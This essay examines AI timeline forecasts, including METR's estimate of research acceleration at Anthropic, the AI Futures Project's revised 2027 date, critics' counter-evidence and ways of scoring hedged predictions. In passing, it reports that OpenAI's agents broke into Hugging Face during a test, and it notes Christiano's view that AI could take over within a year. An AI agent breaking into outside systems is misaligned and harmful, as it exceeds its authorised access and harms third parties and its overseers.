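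They estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. METR's figures lead to about the same number, because an acceleration of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is roughly 0.7. If the true acceleration were 1.3, at the low end of what METR thought plausible, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher known for careful estimates of this kind, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. So the low end of METR's range would have surprised few forecasters.

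Lifland and colleagues estimated a date from the speed-up in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. The trend in how much of Anthropic's research its AI handles gave late 2027, and the trend in employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a match to a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the result later, because it implied slower growth than the model would otherwise assume.

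The methods agree fairly well, but several use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's index overstates real progress, the error affects more than one method.

The group's earlier model also gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4% and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not (both of these figures are invented). After reading the report, the forecaster should put the chance that the speed-up is real at 25%. Someone who never trusted the model's 4% would end up much higher. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion, which is a reason to be less confident in the new date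 than the post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", suggests.

The forecasters wrote that they were publishing quickly because the subject was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That advocacy is a good reason to seek a second opinion on the date, but not to dismiss it.

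Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also found it odd that three METR researchers could change so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. He thought people were belatedly correcting an earlier failure to update. Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, went further than the AI Futures Project. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months on the current path, and he called for a pause.

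### The evidence against 2027

OpenAI released its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November, eight days after the revision. The company estimates that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13%.

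Progress that fast seems to support a near date, but the agents still failed at about two-thirds of the longer tasks. They handled 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

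People still led in producing ideas, which matter most for the superhuman researcher milestone. The researchers in charge of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited the assistant with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last.

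OpenAI's overall pace also looks much steadier than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, says OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate for leading models since late 2024 was 14 points a year. That makes OpenAI about 17% faster than the wider trend, whereas METR found a 90% acceleration at Anthropic. The comparison is inexact because the two companies use different versions of the index and different baselines. But if the acceleration METR describes were industry-wide, it should be visible at OpenAI as well. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up.

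Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made the fullest case against the near date. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculated from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted in the AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on benchmarks, the standard tests forecasters rely on, were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

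His figure of 16 minutes and OpenAI's figure of two to four hours describe much the same agents, but his uses an 80% success rate and OpenAI's is close to 50%. A writer can make AI look weak or strong by choosing which figure to quote, just as people can take different years from one forecast. The stricter rate is probably more relevant to a company deciding whether to replace its researchers, though an agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if somebody can quickly spot the failures.

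A large gap between time horizons on benchmarks and in real work wouldn't delay AGI for long if both horizons were growing at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening. That covers only five months, and the tasks may have changed as researchers gave their agents harder work. If the slow growth continues, it will be hard to reconcile with forecasts of a superhuman researcher in 2027.

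Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as an explanation. Anthropic could have spent more on staff, data or experiments. But if more of the acceleration came from spending, less of it came from AI, and the forecast for 2027 depends on how much AI contributed.

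Naam, who is among the strongest critics of METR's and the AI Futures Project's numbers, doesn't accuse them of shortening dates for money. He praised both groups as honest and mission-oriented, and said they had done their best before real-world data existed.

### What did the longer dates cost?

There is little sign that the revisions reduced funding, which is the easiest loss to check for. MIRI's two biggest gifts arrived in early 2026, around the time newspapers reported that the forecast date had moved later. Lightcone, which had advertised its part in *AI 2027*, raised enough to survive, and Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety kept growing rapidly. These donors might have given even more if the forecasts had stayed short.

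It is harder to tell whether the safety groups lost access to lawmakers. Krishnan and Sacks were powerful opponents, and the longer dates gave them an argument, though they may not have needed it. Obsolete places them in a camp that already feared overregulation and saw a fresh chance to weaken the case for regulation. During the same period, California passed SB 53, a major AI safety bill, and some members of Congress took a new interest in AGI. The longer forecasts may have hurt the safety groups with officials who already disagreed with them and made little difference elsewhere.

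Kokotajlo's standing with the press seems to have survived a revision that would probably ruin a forecaster without a good record. eWeek mocked the delay to "humanity's end" but explained in the same article why he still mattered, mainly citing a 2021 blog post in which he had anticipated the rise of chatbots. Scott Alexander thought that post had got most things right, though he listed some errors, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

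Critics mention the loss of public trust most often, but nobody appears to have measured it. A survey could have asked the same people before and after January 2026 how much they trusted AI safety groups and whether they had heard that the forecast date had moved.

Older forecasts show that missed expectations can cost AI researchers money. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI research had not delivered the major impact its supporters had promised, and Britain cut most of its funding for the field. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, but they did not have it by the end of 2023. Simon's forecast and the British cuts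 did not involve safety groups, whose donors may react differently to a missed forecast. The British government cut funding because the machines didn't work well enough, but safety donors are paying to prevent something and may be relieved when it is late.

By autumn 2026 the political mood was very different. Amodei called for AI companies to slow down on 12 September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, did not. METR's report and the project's move to 2027 came later, so neither can explain this change in mood. The April and August revisions had already shortened the forecasts, but only by a fairly small amount, and the August post said timelines had changed little.

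Incidents are a more likely cause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and other hacking cases followed. OpenAI's records show that the working time its researchers devoted to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and the company says growth picked up significantly after its response to the incident. These records cover effort inside one company and don't directly measure how lawmakers regard safety groups. Still, they are consistent with Engagious's focus groups, where an account of the same incident persuaded people who had not been persuaded by warnings from AI company heads.

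Safety groups could separate the two causes by publishing how many lawmakers asked to meet them each week of 2026. If requests rose in late July and barely moved after the new forecast on 10 November, the incidents caused most of the interest. If requests jumped again after the forecast, dates would matter more to politicians than the experiments on the public suggest.

### Do moves in both directions clear the forecasters?

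In the winter of 2025, the group announced that its scenario was running late. The announcement was embarrassing and gave the group's opponents in the White House something to use against it. A group that chose dates only to alarm people would have had no reason to make such an announcement, so it is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that forecasters name a date they don't believe and stick to it.

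We can learn less from the direction of a revision than it seems, because an honest median tends to move later as time passes without AGI. At the start of 2027, the invented forecaster gives a 4% chance of AGI that year and has a median at the end of 2034. If 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to about October 2035. A median can therefore move later by most of a year just because time has passed, without any error or bad faith. Jumps towards earlier dates need new evidence, and a sceptic should examine that evidence more closely than the jump itself.

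Motivated reasoning is also compatible with revisions in both directions. Forecasters who like short timelines might accept evidence for them within days and take months to accept evidence against them. The November revision took five days. A fair comparison would require knowing when the evidence for the earlier lengthening became available, which is hard to date because signs of slow progress accumulate gradually, whereas a METR report has a publication date. It would be easier to compare how much checking the group did each time, since it published the November forecast with a warning about possible errors.

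The record covers forecasters, but the charge is mostly about the people who use their forecasts. A fundraiser could cite the AI Futures Project in April 2025, switch to a more alarming source in January 2026 and return in November, without any forecaster doing anything wrong. The best available example is evidence against such switching. 80,000 Hours, which recruits people for AI work, dropped "by 2030" from its strategy page earlier in the year. In August it was still writing "within the next decade", although Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved earlier, to November 2027. It had adopted a later date and, for months, did not use the opportunity to return to an earlier one.

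## How can groups be held to a hedged or revised date?

In 2025, 80,000 Hours told readers that AGI by 2030 was plausible. Plausible things often don't happen, so if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, nobody will be able to show that 80,000 Hours got its date wrong. Honest forecasters have to hedge, but some hedges leave almost nothing for other people to check later, even though a hedged forecast can still be checkable.

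### What each hedge lets the speaker say later

| Wording | Reply available if the date passes | What a donor or recruit could ask for now |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI is plausible by 2030" | "I never said it was likely" | A probability |
| The most likely year, used as a title | "Our median was later" | The median, and the chance of arrival by the end of the title year |
| "AGI by 2029", with no definition | "It has arrived" or "it nearly has" | A test that an outsider could apply |
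| "By 2028 if trends continue" | "The trends didn't continue" | Which trends, and how likely they are to continue |
| "Before it's too late" | "I never gave a date" | A range of years, or an admission that the speaker has none |

"Plausible" is the easiest of these to fix, because the speaker can give a probability instead. If the year passes without the predicted event, a speaker who meant 45% has more to explain than one who meant 10%.

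It is harder to hold a group to a date that depends on a condition. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if companies and governments don't deliberately slow down. That condition is reasonable, but AI company heads were already calling for a slowdown, so the forecasters should decide in advance how much of a slowdown would excuse a miss.

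A forecast that gives a firm year can still be impossible to score if its milestone is undefined. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore asked what timelines were "even leading up to anymore", since she thought AI was basically at AGI already.

A forecast with a wide range can't be proved too early until the range ends. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI smarter than humans would emerge within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he expected it too soon until 2043. In December 2024, a writer tired of hearing that AI safety advocates had cried wolf asked on Twitter for specific predictions of theirs that had already failed. No reply met the writer's standard, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and it couldn't have turned up failed dates from groups that never named a year.

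### Was "AI 2027" a fair title?

Kokotajlo's team set the scenario in 2027 because that was his median when they started writing. When his median slipped to 2028, they considered moving the story back a year but decided against rewriting a nearly finished draft. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that basically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

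They disclosed this in a footnote. In the version a commenter quotes in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, they wrote that the scenario showed "something like our mode" and that their median was "somewhat longer". Readers couldn't tell from that sentence whether "somewhat" meant one year or five.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the choice of year a bit disingenuous and would have preferred 2029 or 2030. The reader feared that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would decide that these people were always wrong. Another commenter compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone who expects a job to take six months may list only four months of work when asked to write out the steps, because the other two allow for delays they can't foresee. This is a good defence of setting the story in 2027, since writers can't easily include setbacks they haven't thought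 of. It doesn't do much to justify the title, because many people who know the title have never read the story.

One co-author thought a modal year was fine as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were open about it. That rule is loose enough that the invented forecaster with a median of 2034 could use the title "AI 2029", even though the end of 2029 is only the 19th percentile of their forecast.

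Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, argues that the team was predicting doom in about 2027 despite its expressions of uncertainty. Lunt compares them to someone who claims to be highly uncertain about when they will die but names an exact second on a Thursday in 2073. The criticism is logically unfair, because a forecast that leaves a large chance of a later date isn't a prediction of 2027, though people do remember it as one.

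Yudkowsky disliked the title too. In the comments on his December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he called it "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He hadn't complained when the scenario came out because he didn't think it would have any effect. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed him early on and would probably have changed the title if he had asked, and Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

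Kokotajlo also recalled arguing for a title without a year, "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He then looked up the survey his team had used to choose the name and found that he had ranked it third, behind "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". In hindsight, he thought that only his third choice would have been better than the title they used. Someone else pointed out that even the web address proposed for that title contained 2027.

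Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, defended naming the year, arguing that people who believe timelines are this short should say so loudly, partly so that they can be corrected if they turn out to be wrong. A member of the AI Futures Project agreed but added that the scenario was "obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027". These positions are hard to reconcile, because people can only be corrected about something they predicted. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, the title will look prophetic, and if it doesn't, the authors can point to the footnote. A fair judge would ignore both the title and the footnote and score the probability the authors gave in April 2025 to superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027.

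### The dates Yudkowsky didn't quite give

Yudkowsky (2025) wrote the post to test his belief that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had held bad timelines, and that these timelines controlled its funding. His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy employee, whose median estimate was about 30 years away. He recalls staff telling him that MIRI should expect decisions about its grants to be based on roughly such views. If so, a late date was most likely to please this funder, whereas the usual charge assumes that an early one would.

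Cotra's report gives probabilities that anyone can quote. It puts the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky has published nothing comparable, so a commenter tried to infer his dates from a bet and a tweet. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Their child would start kindergarten in about September 2028. The commenter took "a fair chance" to mean 50% and so arrived at a median of late 2028.

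A half-serious bet and a tweet are weak support for that. Yudkowsky has written that the bet doesn't necessarily represent a strong view of his. He began the tweet by trying to dampen the excitement about ChatGPT, and predicted that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". "A fair chance" could mean 30% or 70%.

Yudkowsky replied that people do better to say "I don't know" than to say "a bunch of wrong stuff". He explained that he had told Cotra her timelines were too long only because she was entitled to ask in which direction he thought she was wrong. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because Yudkowsky had repeatedly called people who believed in 2050 fools and had rarely objected to very early dates. The commenter thought this implied a forecast even if Yudkowsky didn't intend one.

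Both have a point. Someone can show that a method is bad without having a better date, but calling a timeline "too long" is a claim about the date. By saying it, Yudkowsky committed himself to a greater than 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and people can fairly hold him to that, though not to 2028.

The two sides were also forecasting different events. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, enough to double it in about four years. An AI could kill everyone without first causing that growth. Barnett still considered 2050 a reasonable median for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, and his own median was about 2045.

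An earlier essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, tried to hold Yudkowsky to his record by arguing that he had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later wrote that a second version would either drop or more explicitly defend their overall claim about how far to defer to him. Old remarks can show that someone has been wrong before, but they don't substitute well for a forecast.

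### How much does one miss prove?

Suppose two models of AI progress seem equally credible. One gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and the other gives 10%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the 50% model had given that outcome a 50% chance and the 10% model had given it 90%. Belief in the 50% model should therefore fall to:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 ÷ 0.70, or about 36%

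The Brier score measures the accuracy of a single forecast, and lower scores are better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| | Model giving 50% | Model giving 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the model beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Belief if AGI hasn't arrived | 36% | 64% |
| Brier score if AGI hasn't arrived | 0.25 | 0.01 |
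| Belief if AGI has arrived | 83% | 17% |
| Brier score if AGI has arrived | 0.25 | 0.81 |

A drop from 50% to 36% is real evidence against the 50% model, but not enough to reject it. Brier scores make the gap look bigger than it is. If the true chance had been 30%, both models would have an expected score of 0.25, so neither would be the better forecast, and luck would determine which one scored better.

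But if the same two models disagreed by as much on further, separate questions, belief in the bolder one would fall to about 24% after two misses, 15% after three and 9% after four. *Consider chilling out in 2028* asks when people who keep betting on a date and losing should stop and reconsider, and these figures give a rough answer. One reader replied by asking whether the writer would bet their life savings against 2030 if forecasters had a median of 2027 in 2025 and a median of 2030 in 2028. Another recalled that the cryptocurrency network Ethereum had repeatedly delayed a major change to its system. In June 2022 the reader's brother bet that the change would take at least two more years, but it happened that September.

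A small question with a clear answer can be more informative than an argument about tweets. According to a commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Paul Christiano had given an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given 16%. AI systems reached the gold standard that year. Both forecasts scored badly, with Brier scores of 0.85 and 0.71 (lower is better). Because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour him by two to one, on this evidence alone.

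titotal, a blogger who has criticised *AI 2027*, objected that nobody can call Open Philanthropy's forecasts bad when AGI hasn't arrived. That is right about the final score. It overlooks what people can learn on the way, since the same forecasters often make predictions about things that happen sooner.

### When is it honest to move a date?

Suppose a forecaster always gives AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving in the next year. Their median arrival date is then always ten years away. At the start of 2027, the median is the end of 2036. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the start of 2032, the median moves to the end of 2041. This looks like a prophet postponing the apocalypse, but the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed.

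It is easier to judge the forecaster by a fixed year. At the start of 2027 they give a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. After five quiet years this falls to 29%, because only five years remain. But there was also a 29% chance that AGI would arrive during those five years, in which case the probability would have risen to 100%. The average of the two outcomes is:

0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 29% = about 50%

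So on average the forecaster expected no change, as does anyone whose beliefs are consistent, whatever the shape of their forecast. If they expect the coming year's news to raise their probability that AGI arrives by 2036, they should raise it now. A small fall after each quiet year is normal, but a jump in either direction needs new evidence that the forecaster can name.

This also exposes people who keep postponing the date. If someone has said for ten years that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within two years, then by their own estimate the chance of ten years passing without AGI was one in 32. For someone whose median was always ten years away, it was one in two. The first person should have started doubting the two-year figure long before the decade was over, and if they still repeat it to donors, the donors should ask why.

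The test can't prove much about the AI Futures Project from only a few revisions. It would help if the project began every update with its probability for the same event, such as the arrival of an automated coder by the end of 2028.

The new wording at 80,000 Hours has a different weakness, which is that "within the next decade" moves forward every year without anyone editing the page. A reader in 2025 would take it to end in 2035, and one in 2029 would take it to end in 2039. The footnote about 2030 to 2035 fixes the years, so it belongs in the main text.

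### What groups have tried

| Remedy | Who has used it |
|---|---|
| Numerical forecast of a defined milestone | Cotra; the AI Futures Project |
| Public grading of one's own predictions | The AI Futures Project |
| A bet | Yudkowsky, with Caplan |
| A dated record of private forecasts | Ord and his colleagues |
| A note of the old date on the revised page | 80,000 Hours |
| A correction sent to donors or recruits | No known case |
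| A commitment to change course if the date fails | No known case |

The AI Futures Project has done the most on this, and has published corrections that weaken its own case. titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found errors in the model behind *AI 2027*. The project reported in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that fixing these errors and making other improvements moved the median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the model, using Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The team had earlier offered titotal $500 as thanks, while maintaining that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

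Bets on extinction are less useful than they sound. The believer can't collect after everyone is dead, so the sceptic has to pay first and the believer repays more later if the world survives. For example, a believer might take $100 now and promise $200 in ten years, which is a loan at about 7% a year. An ordinary bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so accepting the bet shows little except a willingness to borrow at 7%. A bet on an earlier milestone, such as an automated coder by 2029, avoids this problem because it can be settled while both people are alive.

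Dated records take little effort to make and can settle arguments years later. In 2017 Ord asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their forecasts for AGI without seeing each other's. When Yudkowsky accused the Oxford group of having long timelines, Ord shared the medians: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Their middle value is 2034, much earlier than Cotra's date. The record is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, but outsiders saw it only eight years after it was made, when Ord chose to share it.

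Some people don't want to publish a forecast when they make it. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that openness would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. Someone replied that people should publish hashes of beliefs they can't share. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. It is practically impossible to work out the text from the code, but changing a single letter of the text changes the code. A group could therefore publish the code now and the forecast in 2030, and readers could check that the forecast hadn't been altered.

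The group would have to add some random characters to the text before hashing it, or an outsider could hash "AGI by 2028", "AGI by 2029" and so on until one matched. It would also have to publish only one hash, because a group that published ten could later reveal only the forecast that came true. A hash wouldn't help today's donors, because they still couldn't read the forecast.

Outsiders can keep records too. *2025 in AI predictions* collects remarks by well-known people, including Elon Musk's claim that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything", so his prediction will be easy to check.

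### Telling the people who acted on the old date

A correction on a website doesn't reach earlier readers unless they come back. A student who left a degree in 2025 after reading "by 2030" may never see the footnote that 80,000 Hours added, though they may need it more than a new reader does. Organisations usually have the email addresses of their donors and of people they have advised, so they could email them when a forecast changes enough to affect a decision, and explain what the old figure was and why it changed. They should do this whether the date moves earlier or later, or the corrections would also be a form of selective emphasis.

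Emailing supporters about revised dates can drive some of them away. One extra reminder email made about 15 more of every thousand DanChurchAid supporters unsubscribe. A charity that emailed supporters about every two-month shift in a median forecast would deserve to lose subscribers too, because few decisions depend on shifts that small. But someone three years into a five-year plan should be told about a change from 2029 to 2034.

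The commenter who wanted 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its old focus suggested that the trigger could be AI investment falling below "$X billion per year" or models failing to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. The commenter left the numbers blank, and choosing them is the hard part because investment could collapse for financial reasons while research continued, and AI systems have often passed benchmarks without becoming AGI.

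80,000 Hours seems not to have adopted the idea. It could reasonably refuse to reverse its strategy automatically in 2030, because it gives AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by then. A promise to hold a public review would suit a hedged forecast better. For instance, it could promise to hold one, with outside sceptics on the panel, if a named group of forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2035 below 20%. The estimate should come from outside 80,000 Hours, which could otherwise avoid a review by keeping its own estimate at 20% or above.

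### The same rules for sceptics

People who expect a plateau can be just as evasive, and Lunt deserves credit for trying not to be. Lunt imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about how wrong *AI 2027* had been, then realised that this wouldn't count without a public prediction. Lunt's predictions for the end of 2027 include that AI will not outperform most coders or AI researchers, and that there will be broad agreement that large language models are reaching a plateau.

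Some of the predictions on the list have the faults Lunt finds in other people's forecasts. None of the predictions has a probability. Lunt predicted that AI wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", an exception that would excuse almost any breakthrough. Whether "nothing particularly scary happens" depends on whom you ask, and many people in Engagious's focus groups were horrified by the attack on Hugging Face. Lunt also predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". If METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is right, it already counts against that prediction, but "meaningfully" leaves room for argument. Marcus's claim that AGI won't arrive in Trump's second term is easier to check, provided he says what he would accept as AGI.

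Sceptics also have an unearned advantage, because until AGI arrives, whoever gives it the lowest probability gets the best score every year. In 2027 and 2028, someone who gives AGI a 1% chance each year will outscore someone who gives it 10%, even if AGI arrives in 2029. Scoring predictions about nearer events corrects for this. According to a commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the most expensive AI training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that runs would cost $1 billion by 2025. The commenter thought the superforecasters had massively underestimated progress. Anyone who put off a career change because superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 should hear about that error too.
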